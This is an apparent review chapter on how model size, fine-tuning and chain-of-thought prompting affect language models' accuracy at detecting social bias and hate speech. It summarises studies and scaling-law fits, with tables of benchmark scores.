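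Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned different models from the ones they prompted, so their results can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from other differences between the models. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) come closer to separating them in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, mostly of hate speech and abuse, and tested them on 17 tasks. Most scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

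| Qwen3 model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4B, zero-shot | 50.4 |
| 0.6B, fine-tuned | 29.4 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 70.3 |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning the 4B model added 20 points, and moving from that model to a fine-tuned 32B model added another 1.4. The 4B model scored much higher than the 0.6B model, partly because the 0.6B model often failed to answer "yes" or "no". The 32B model's extra points came mostly from a few tasks. For example, it gained 6 points at sorting sexist posts into fine categories but did not improve on the three tasks from the HASOC hate-speech dataset.

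OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, used zero-shot, averaged 55.3 and beat the fine-tuned 4B model on three of the 17 tasks. GPT-5 mini is old and was small for its generation. But in Ibrahim and Zaki's results, Claude Opus 5 trailed a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on implicit hate, which suggests that newer and larger models still don't always match fine-tuned ones.

### When the largest fine-tuned model comes last

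A comparison on news text seems to show that a larger model can even do worse. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) fine-tuned four models on Spinde and colleagues' collection of news sentences (BABE). They then tested the models on held-out BABE sentences and, without further training, on the 300 articles that Fan and colleagues annotated (BASIL).

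They also tried zero-shot models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each news sentence, these models scored whether "This example is biased" or "This example is not biased" followed from it. Performance is measured in macro-F1 over the biased and neutral classes.

| Model | Fine-tuned: BABE | Fine-tuned: BASIL | Zero-shot: BABE | Zero-shot: BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
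| RoBERTa (base if fine-tuned, large if zero-shot) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.61 | – | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BART-large | – | – | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Three of the four zero-shot models did no better than chance on BABE. Fahs and colleagues suggest that the method is a poor test for bias because slanted wording often leaves a sentence's factual claim unchanged. DeBERTa-v3-large, the largest of the fine-tuned models, performed worst of them on both datasets, while DistilBERT matched BERT despite being 40% smaller.

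Fahs and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. RoBERTa's original training data included a lot of news, which may have prepared it for BABE. DeBERTa may have had too little training. It had only about 2,700 sentences to learn from, and the researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. They also used one learning rate for all four models, and it was lower than is usual for this method.

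Under-training seems the better explanation for DeBERTa's last place. Majumdar and colleagues trained the same model on roughly 22,000 texts, with a learning rate chosen for each model, and it beat RoBERTa-base at deciding whether a text was biased (F1 of 0.94 against 0.92). Training choices can matter a lot on BABE too. Fahs and colleagues cite earlier work in which RoBERTa-base scored 0.93 after full fine-tuning and a search for good settings, although that work split the data differently. The models ranked in the same order on BASIL, but this is consistent with under-training because the same trained models were tested on both datasets, and a poorly trained DeBERTa would do badly on both.

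The comparison also used one random seed and one split, with about 740 test sentences, so the three-point gap between DeBERTa and BERT on BABE could be due to chance. More importantly, all of these models have fewer than half a billion parameters, and none can follow written instructions as a chatbot does. Their ranking shows that a larger model can perform worse than a smaller one when labelled data are scarce, but it isn't direct evidence about frontier models.

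### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the labels

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) expresses the common expectation that larger models are better at catching nuanced or context-dependent hate. Size could help because a larger model can store more facts about groups, stereotypes, historical allusions and coded terms, which a detector needs to recognize what "states' rights" can imply.

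This part of the explanation is plausible but mostly untested. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models could spot coded language in Chinese online reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2, a very large model, had the highest F1, but the small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. The models came from different families and the codes often concealed ordinary complaints, so this is only weak evidence about prejudice. Dogwhistles are phrases with a hateful meaning that only insiders recognise. *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier work that tested a model's ability to recognise them in context on just five examples.

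Majumdar and colleagues' results for less common targets are mixed. Llama 70B had the highest F1 of the prompted models for nearly every characteristic, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen 72B did worse than the smaller GLM in many of the rarer categories, such as disability, age and socioeconomic status. This suggests that larger models don't reliably know more about these groups, or that such knowledge isn't enough to detect bias against them.

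A larger model won't necessarily have learned where a dataset's annotators drew the line between classes. For example, it may have learned everything about the stereotype in "Women are naturally more caring than men" but not whether the annotators counted flattering stereotypes as bias.

Edman and colleagues retrained their 4B model nine times, each time leaving out the training examples from one of the nine test datasets. The average score was 56.4, compared with 50.4 zero-shot and 70.3 with all the data. About 14 of the 20 points gained from fine-tuning therefore depended on examples from the dataset being tested. On six of the 17 tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than with no fine-tuning.

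Three of those six tasks involve deciding whether abuse has a specific target. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets used different guidelines or collected their texts differently, since 51% of the training examples in one dataset were "targeted", compared with 85% and 88% in the other two. Different boundaries explain only part of the 14 points, because a few tasks had no counterpart in the other datasets and the model had to learn to answer a new question.

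The written definition of bias also affects how people rate it. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 people and four language models rated news articles for bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Each person saw one of three definitions for each kind of bias. For linguistic bias, people's average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same idea made little difference.

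Changing the definition of linguistic bias moved the models' average ratings further than people's, by up to 1.47 points for GPT-4o, 1.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.25 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.08 for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger models depended on the definition at least as much as the small ones, and for gender bias they depended on it more than Llama 8B, whose ratings barely moved. A model that follows instructions ought to change its answer when the definition changes, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Wessel and colleagues compared ratings, not accuracy, so they didn't test whether a larger model applies a given definition more correctly. Edman and colleagues left definitions and annotation guidelines out of their prompts because many datasets don't provide them, so their results don't show how far these would help a large model close the gap with fine-tuned models.

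## Scaling laws fitted to social judgements

To estimate how much a larger model would improve, researchers test many models and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates error to model size or training compute. Comparing two models shows only which one does better. The scaling laws described here were fitted to social judgements related to bias detection, such as whom to save in an accident or how a group of people will answer a survey, but not to bias detection itself. Some of them apply to bias detection much better than others.

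### Fitting a line to 75 models

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters on such dilemmas. Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios that differed in nine factors, including the characters' age, gender and social status and whether they were crossing legally.

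Takemoto then estimated how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices. For example, if changing a character from elderly to young makes the model 30 percentage points more likely to spare them, the effect of age is 0.30. Each model has a list of nine such effects, and 40 million human decisions provide a matching list for people. The distance *D* between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. It would be zero if every factor had the same effect on the model's choices as it does on people's, on average.

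A power law relates this distance to model size *S*:

*D* = *k* × *S*^(−α), or equivalently log *D* = log *k* − α log *S*.

The second form is a straight line, so fitting the law means running an ordinary linear regression on the logarithms. Takemoto found α = 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. A model ten times larger should have 10^(−0.10) = 0.79 times the distance, a cut of about 21%. Halving the distance requires a model 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024 times larger.

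That last figure is imprecise because a small change in α changes it greatly. Halving the distance takes a model about 550 times the size if α is 0.11, and about 2,200 times the size if α is 0.09. When Takemoto also controlled for model family, release date and reasoning, α for models without extended reasoning was 0.12, which lowers the figure to about 320.

The data also don't settle whether the relationship is a power law. Takemoto tried a logarithmic formula, in which every tenfold increase in size removes a fixed amount of distance instead of a fixed proportion. It had an R² (the share of variance that a formula explains) of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the power law, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is for variance in *D* and the other for variance in log *D*. The choice hardly matters within the tested range, but at large enough sizes the logarithmic formula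 would predict a negative distance, while a power law never reaches zero.

### The unexplained half of the variance

An R² of 0.50 means that model size accounts for half of the variation in log *D*. The other half is scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of about 0.095 in log₁₀ *D*, so a typical model lies about 24% above the line or 20% below it. This scatter is as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size.

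If the scatter follows a bell curve, it's possible to work out how often a larger model will be closer to people than a smaller one:

| Increase in size | Predicted distance (smaller model = 1) | Chance that the larger model is closer to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.93 | 59% |
| 10 times | 0.79 | 77% |
| 100 times | 0.63 | 93% |
| 1,000 times | 0.50 | 99% |

The law is therefore quite good at predicting averages over many models and poor at predicting one model. A developer who builds a model ten times larger should expect a 21% smaller distance than an average model of the old size has, but the 95% range runs from 48% smaller to 22% larger. (This may be too pessimistic for very large models, which seem to cluster more tightly around the line.)

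R² also depends on the range of sizes tested. With the same slope and scatter, halving that range on the logarithmic scale would have reduced R² to 0.20. The law would be of very little help in choosing between a few current models of similar size.

Reasoning explains part of the scatter. In Takemoto's fit, the distance was about 30% smaller for models with extended reasoning than for other models at 1 billion parameters, but only about 9% smaller at 100 billion. Release date explained almost none of the scatter, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for training methods to change. The sizes of the closed models are third-party estimates. Some of the 75 configurations are closely related, such as successive versions of DeepSeek V3, so they provide less independent evidence than 75 unrelated models would.

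The exponent probably doesn't carry over to bias detection, because Takemoto measured the choices that models make, which is closer to showing bias than to detecting it. Matching human choices is also the wrong target for a detector. If people tend to save a high-status character over a low-status one, a model scores well for doing the same, but a good detector should flag a text that argues for such a preference. The warning about scatter does carry over. If detection scores vary this much between models of the same size, one large model beating one small model is weak evidence about the effect of size.

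### Predicting accuracy from compute in two steps

Takemoto's models differed in training data and methods as well as size. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, removed most of those differences. They used 85 models with the same architecture, all trained on the same collection of web text. Only the size and the amount of training varied, with total compute between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The models had three kinds of prediction to make:

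- **Opinions:** how people of a given country, age, religiosity and so on answered the World Values Survey.
- **Behaviour:** what a participant in a psychological experiment chose next, given their earlier choices and rewards.
- **Life changes:** how a participant in a long-running American study answered in 2019, given their answers since 1986.

Accuracy is hard to extrapolate from small models. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 40% but gives another answer 45%. It has improved a lot, but its accuracy hasn't changed because its answer is still wrong. Loss reflects this progress, because it falls whenever the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Ziems and colleagues therefore made their predictions in two steps.

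First, they fitted a power law from compute to loss, using the best-performing mix of model size and training length at each level of compute. Compute explained 97% of the variance in loss for behaviour, 88% for life changes and 85% for opinions. Second, they took 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and fitted a line or an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. Chaining the two fits gives the accuracy to expect from a given amount of compute. (For opinions they skipped the second step, because the loss already measures how far the predicted answers are from the real ones.)

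In one of the behaviour tasks, for example, participants repeatedly choose between options and learn which pays best. The most accurate model predicted 72% of their choices, with a loss of 0.7. By the second fit, 90% accuracy requires a loss of 0.2, which by the first fit takes about 40 times more compute. Predicting life changes looks much harder. The best model was right 65% of the time, and another five points would take over 1,000 times more compute. Even if the loss fell to zero, the fitted line would reach only 77%.

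These extrapolations go far beyond the data and depend on the formula used. For opinions in Myanmar, Ziems and colleagues estimate that the gap between predicted and real answers, currently 0.48 at best, will approach zero with 83 times the compute. They assume that every tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap by a fixed 0.25. If 0.25 is instead the exponent in the power law they state for loss, 83 times the compute would leave a gap of about 0.16, a third of the original.

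The second step also has a weakness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss on general text tracks ability closely when models are trained on the same data. The 35 open models came from seven families with different training data, so models with equal loss may differ more in accuracy than the smooth curve implies.

### What scaled quickly, slowly or not at all

Most of the opinion and behaviour tasks improved quickly with compute. The four that scaled best all involved choosing between options with independent and stable payoffs. But for about a third of the behaviour tasks, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to help. This table gives the share of variance explained at each step for some of the tasks:

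| What the model predicts | Compute to loss | Loss to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between options with stable payoffs | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Purchases based on reviews of varying trustworthiness | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Willingness to wait for a larger reward | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Risky choices, first study | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Risky choices, second study | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Choices between options with linked payoffs | 0.00 | 0.75 |

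The risky-choice studies test for biases such as risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option over a gamble that pays more on average. In the second study, loss barely predicted accuracy, and the fall in loss with compute wasn't statistically significant.

Ziems and colleagues suggest that risk aversion is too idiosyncratic. People differ in how much risk they accept, and the same person can differ from one session to the next. If someone would take a particular gamble 60% of the time, no model of any size can correctly predict more than 60% of their choices on it. Annotators' mistakes limit measured accuracy in a similar way. A flat curve could therefore mean either that larger models have already learned everything predictable about these choices or that they are failing to learn what remains.

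Another possible explanation is that the models had seen too few examples of such experiments. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on the behaviour data. Larger models still did no better than smaller ones on the second risky-choice study, although they did better on two comparison tasks that had scaled well before. A lack of examples therefore probably isn't the explanation, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

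*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 45 models that predicted how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular, and 100 is a perfect prediction. Scores for the Qwen2.5 chat models rose from −12 at 3 billion parameters to 24 at 32 billion and 28 at 72 billion. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41. Risky choices and Moral Machine dilemmas were harder for the models than ordinary opinion questions.

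Detecting bias means judging the argument in a text and doesn't require knowing how much risk a particular person accepts, so the failure on risk aversion matters less here than it may seem.

The opinion results are closer to bias detection, since predicting how a group will answer a survey resembles predicting how annotators will vote on whether a post is offensive. But Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. Hu and colleagues found that such training improves predictions where people mostly agree and worsens them where people disagree most. Many disputed posts fall into the second group, so a chatbot may improve less with size on those posts.

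General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. In a sample of the web text used to train the 85 models, Ziems and colleagues counted 27,107 mentions of Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar. A detector also needs background knowledge about a group to recognise stereotypes of it, so greater general ability may help less with prejudice against groups that web text rarely mentions. This would fit larger models' mixed results on the rarer targets in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark.

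### When a higher average hides a decline

Smooth curves are less common than the successes suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Performance on one commonsense test scaled smoothly in one research group's set-up but erratically in another's. The irregular curves may still be partly predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network trained to forecast task accuracy had 44% less error across 66 tasks than the usual formulas.

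Even a smooth rise can hide a problem, as research on theory of mind shows. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. In the standard test, John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket. If John was away, he has a false belief and will look in the box, but if he watched the move, he has a true belief and will look in the basket.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 such passages to 41 open models. Average accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size, training data and chat training together explained 44% of the variance. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

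Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same passages but separated the two kinds of belief. Size improved the answers about false beliefs and harmed those about true ones. The wording also mattered. Half of the passages end with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the other half with one such as "John goes to get the book from the". These are the results for four sizes of the OLMo 2 model, before any chat training:

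| Passage | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average of the four | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average rises at every step, by 21 points in total, while accuracy on true-belief questions that use "thinks" falls by 40 points. A scaling law fitted to the average would not show that fall.

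The likely cause is the word "thinks". People tend to write "Alex thinks that Bo left" when Bo may not have left, and "Alex knows" when they are sure. A model can learn from this to treat "thinks" as a sign of a mistaken belief, even when the character saw everything. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea by changing the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model. They calculated the difference between its activity on the "thinks" passages and on the others, then added that difference while the model processed a "goes to get" passage. This made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Trott and colleagues found that people have the same tendency, and that it is stronger in larger models.

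Bias detection also has two classes with opposite right answers, so it could have the same problem. The name of a minority group might make a model more likely to flag both an attack on the group and a harmless mention of it. Neither study tested whether this tendency grows with size. But accuracy on the two classes did move in opposite directions in Majumdar and colleagues' results without examples, where the larger Llama wrongly flagged fewer neutral texts than the smaller one but missed more biased ones. A useful scaling law for detection would need a separate curve for each kind of error.

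### When the largest model writes less

Moral reasoning also doesn't follow the expected pattern, but in another way. *MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might require the model to notice that a particular person could be harmed. Each criterion's weight depends on how important the expert considers it. A second model checks which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets.

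The largest model didn't score highest in any of five model families. The middle size did best in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the smallest did best in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families. For example, the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b satisfied 54.5% of the criteria for weighing moral considerations against each other, compared with 47.0% for GPT-oss-120b. Scores on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge also barely predicted scores on this test.

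Larger models can score lower without being worse at moral reasoning, because the score depends on what a model writes down and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. *MOREBENCH* suggests that larger models do more of their reasoning internally and so write fewer intermediate steps. When its researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families, all except Gemini.

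The correction is crude. It divides the score by the length of the reasoning in thousands of characters, so a 2,000-character text that scores 50 drops to 25, while a 1,000-character text that scores 40 stays at 40. The corrected score favours short reasoning about as plainly as the original favours long reasoning. For the closed models, the researchers could often see only a summary of the reasoning, which makes length even harder to interpret.

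This result is the least relevant in this section to the accuracy of labels, because a detector can reach the right label after a short explanation or none. The result matters more when moderators rely on the explanation, for instance to decide an appeal against a post's removal. A larger model might label the post more accurately but give moderators fewer of the considerations they need.

### Extrapolating detection error

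Some studies test tasks closer to bias detection but compare only a few model sizes. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had models compare replies to hateful posts. The larger model in a family agreed with people more often than the smaller one in 46 of 72 comparisons in one setting and 59 of 72 in another. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) had 12 models judge social biases and found that more parameters did not always bring their judgements closer to human values. Both results are consistent with a general trend of improvement with size, though with a lot of variation.

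A power law fitted to only two model sizes is a poor guide to how larger models will perform. In Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, the average of Llama's two error rates (biased texts missed and neutral texts wrongly flagged) fell from 40% at 8 billion parameters to 34% at 70 billion without examples in the prompt. A power law through those points has an exponent of about 0.075, so halving the error would take a model about 10,000 times larger. With ten examples in the prompt, the average fell from 38.5% to 30.5%, which gives an exponent of about 0.11 and a model about 600 times larger. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 16 even though they come from the same two models, and with only two points there is no way to check whether a power law fits at all.

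Wrong gold labels would distort even a scaling law fitted to many models. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the models' mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, measured error flattens towards 10% as models improve, while true error keeps falling. A formula for detection error therefore needs a constant term for labelling errors, or the flattening will look like a limit on what larger models can learn.

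## Asking a model to reason step by step before labelling

Chain-of-thought prompting uses an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to get the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. It requires no extra training or larger model. How much it helps depends heavily on how well the model does without it, which is one reason the early studies seem to disagree.

### How a reasoning trace changes the label

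A model that answers directly chooses a label *y* for a text *x* according to the probabilities p(*y* | *x*). With chain of thought, it first writes a reasoning trace *z* and then chooses the label according to p(*y* | *x*, *z*). The trace acts as extra input because everything the model writes depends on the text before it. A trace that spells out a stereotype makes the label "biased" more likely, but an irrelevant one may lead to a wrong label.

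Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different traces. The overall probability of a label is an average over all the traces that the model might write:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over traces *z*.

Self-consistency samples several reasoning traces and takes the majority label as an estimate of the most probable label overall. If each of five traces independently has a 70% chance of leading to the right label, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that figure falls to 32%. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but makes a mistake the model usually makes even more likely.

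Researchers use the term "chain of thought" loosely. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, the "chain-of-thought" prompt lists questions for the model to consider but allows it to output only a score or label. Because the model doesn't write out its reasoning, the results don't show how doing so would affect its scores or labels.

### One implied stereotype, three answers

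*Using Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Interpretable Recognition of Social Bias* (Tian, Dige and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for reasoning. Their later paper, *On The Role of Reasoning in the Identification of Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), includes the reasoning traces that Llama-2-Chat-70B wrote about this pair of sentences: "My neighbor is Hispanic. He doesn't speak English." The gold label is "reinforces stereotypes" because together the sentences suggest that Hispanic people don't speak English, even though neither is an insult and both could be true of one man.

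The researchers used three prompts:

- **Answer first.** The model had to begin with "yes" or "no". It began with "No" and then explained that it is wrong to infer someone's language skills from their ethnicity. That is a good reason to answer "yes", but it came too late. The model's final choice was "does not reinforce stereotypes".
- **Analysis first.** The model had to analyse the sentences before giving any answer. It noted that the second sentence could reinforce a stereotype about Hispanic people, drifted into advice about not making assumptions, and ended up undecided.
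- **Analysis and summary first.** The model wrote a similar analysis but then had to condense it into one sentence. The summary named the stereotype, and the model chose the right answer.

Even the model's first explanation refers to the stereotype, so that information was available from the start. Reasoning helped only if the relevant point was still prominent when the model chose its answer.

In all three versions, the researchers used a second message to ask the model to choose between "reinforces", "does not reinforce" and "not enough information". They sampled five traces for each pair, discarded the undecided and unreadable answers, and took a majority vote of the rest. A pair with two votes for "reinforces", one for "does not reinforce" and two undecided would therefore count as "reinforces".

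### Did reasoning help more than size?

Tian and colleagues tested two model sizes from each of three families. The table gives the share of all pairs that each model labelled correctly, so a pair with no usable answer counts as an error. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Answer first | Analysis first | Analysis and summary first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 62.3% | 68.2% | 77.0% |
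| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 50.5% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 64.4% | 62.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 14.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 58.6% | 86.5% | 83.9% |

The 2023 workshop paper concluded that reasoning improved bias detection significantly more than increasing model size did. The later figures support this for Vicuna. The larger model did no better than the smaller one when both answered before any analysis, but it scored 14.7 points higher when it wrote an analysis and a summary first. Size helped more for Llama 2, where going from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters added 13.9 points and reasoning added about 9 at either size. In two of the three model families in the table, the larger models gained more from reasoning than the smaller ones.

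Much of the gain depended on voting. When the researchers sampled only one trace, the best reasoning prompt beat answering first for just three of the six models. Llama-2-Chat-70B's overall accuracy, for example, fell from 63.0% when it answered first to 50.5% with analysis and a summary. Reasoning made it more accurate on the pairs it answered (74.8% against 65.7%), but it gave a usable answer for only 68% of all pairs, compared with 96% before. Sampling five traces gave it more chances to produce at least one usable answer.

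The label doesn't always follow from the trace, either. The researchers read 100 traces per model and found that Llama-2-Chat-70B's answer followed from its analysis in 77% of cases. Adding a summary raised this to 87%, and raised Mixtral's rate from 89% to 99%.

The task was also easier than most bias detection. The stereotypes came from StereoSet, and the sentences labelled "does not reinforce stereotypes" were irrelevant to the sentences before them. For example, a sentence about Africa being large and poor was followed by "Birds are very good listeners". A model could therefore do well by checking whether the two sentences were related. Writing an analysis probably helps with that check, but a moderator needs to tell a stereotype from a harmless remark about the same group.

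The researchers also left out anti-stereotypes, which reverse the usual expectation, as in "Football players are weak". In *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) found that models with under 10 billion parameters often confuse anti-stereotypes with stereotypes or neutral statements when reasoning. Their dataset also includes neutral facts about social groups, which they say earlier datasets lack.

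Reasoning can even lead a model to wrongly flag an irrelevant sentence as biased. Given "My sister is a schoolgirl" and "snakes have no legs", Llama-2-Chat-70B first wrote that the second sentence is a biological fact. It then added that saying this to a schoolgirl might imply that girls are less intelligent, and flagged it.

### The early case against reasoning

By 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt that chain of thought would help models label bias. *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 110 papers containing 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

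Sprague and colleagues' explanation is that a reasoning trace mainly helps a model calculate, by giving it somewhere to put intermediate results. Deciding whether a joke relies on a stereotype involves no such calculation. They also point out that reasoning uses more computation than answering directly, so a fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

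*From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) also found only marginal gains from chain of thought on toxicity and sentiment. It suggests, without testing the idea, that the steps draw the model's attention away from the classification.

Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, argued that large models are so strongly predisposed to certain answers on subjective tasks that showing them someone else's reasoning barely changes their output. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families on two tasks, using 100 online texts for each. In one task, the models identified which of seven groups of emotions a text expressed. In the other, they identified which of six moral concerns it raised, such as care, loyalty or authority. A text could have several labels.

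This set-up differs from Tian and colleagues'. Its prompts contained worked examples, each with a text, an expert's reasoning and the gold labels, while the comparison prompts contained texts and labels but no reasoning. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can learn from human-written reasoning, as well as whether writing its own reasoning helps.

To measure a model's expectations, the researchers shuffled the examples so that the texts, reasoning and labels no longer belonged together. A shuffled prompt shows the model what kind of task it faces and what the answers look like, but contains no useful evidence about which label fits which text. The model's answers must then come mostly from what it already believed. The researchers compared the answers that it gave after the genuine examples with two things:

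1. the gold labels, to measure how accurate it was
2. its own answers after the shuffled examples, to measure how strongly its expectations held

One of the similarity measures was the Jaccard score, the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the gold labels for a text are anger and sadness, and the model answers "anger and surprise" after both the genuine and the shuffled examples. Its answer scores 1/3 against the gold labels and 1 against its own expectations, so it has learned nothing about this text from the genuine examples.

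The larger and more capable models showed this pattern clearly. Their answers after genuine examples were much closer to their answers after examples with shuffled reasoning than to the gold labels. In the weaker models, shuffling the reasoning changed the answers more. The accuracy results were similar. Reasoning brought no improvement on the moral task, and on the emotion task it helped the smallest model a lot and the best ones hardly at all.

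Chochlakis and colleagues judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning traces on the moral task to be plausible readings of the text when the examples were genuine, and 81% when they were shuffled into nonsense. On the emotion task, the figures were 95% and 89%. A plausible trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from the reasoning in its examples. The researchers also noticed that models often missed sarcasm while giving a coherent account of the text's literal meaning.

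The small effect of the genuine examples is more worrying than that of the nonsensical ones, which it is sensible to ignore. One possible explanation is that the gold labels combine the votes of people who disagree, so the examples may contradict each other. The follow-up by Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested this using individual annotators' labels. With ordinary examples, the models generally matched individual annotators better than the combined labels, so combining the votes does seem to hurt performance. With written reasoning, there were fewer runs and the results were less clear.

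But this is only a partial explanation. A much smaller classifier trained on the combined labels did far better than any of the prompted models, so the labels contain a pattern that a model can learn. The large models weren't learning it from the examples in their prompts.

### Seven ways to reason about five tasks

The most thorough comparison is more recent. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning:

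- **Chain of thought:** one trace, then the label.
- **Self-consistency:** several traces and a majority vote.
- **Tree of thoughts:** a search that branches into alternative lines of reasoning, scores them and continues with the most promising.
- **Graph of thoughts:** a similar search that can also merge or revisit lines of reasoning.
- **Bagging of cues:** several separate fragments of reasoning about clues in the text, each with a tentative label, which the method then combines.
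- **Long chain of thought:** one trace of up to 2,048 tokens, four times the usual limit, with room for the model to check itself. This comes closest to the built-in thinking of reasoning models.

They tested four small models and five large ones, with no labelled examples in the main experiment. The five datasets cover news topics, question types, film review sentiment, irony and sarcasm. None of them is about bias. Irony and sarcasm are the closest to bias, because a reader has to infer something the words don't state.

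Guo and colleagues ran every combination five times and averaged the scores. Many of the standard deviations for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are exactly zero, which would be surprising for five runs with as much randomness as they used, so those averages may rest on fewer runs. This table gives the average change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, compared with a direct answer for the five large models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max.

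| Method | Topics, questions and sentiment | Irony and sarcasm | Tokens used by GPT-5.2 (direct = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +0.5 | +0.4 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | +0.9 | +1.3 | 13 |
| Tree of thoughts | −7.0 | +1.0 | 17 |
| Graph of thoughts | −1.0 | +1.4 | 18 |
| Bagging of cues | +0.8 | +0.2 | 4 |
| Long chain of thought | +0.6 | +3.8 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues describe the typical gain from chain of thought and self-consistency on large models as 1% to 3%. Averaged over all five datasets, including the cases where reasoning made results worse, the gain was about half a point for chain of thought and one point for self-consistency. The increase in token use varied between models. On news topics, Kimi-K2 used about 14 times as many tokens for chain of thought as for a direct answer, 70 times as many for self-consistency and nearly 150 times as many for tree search.

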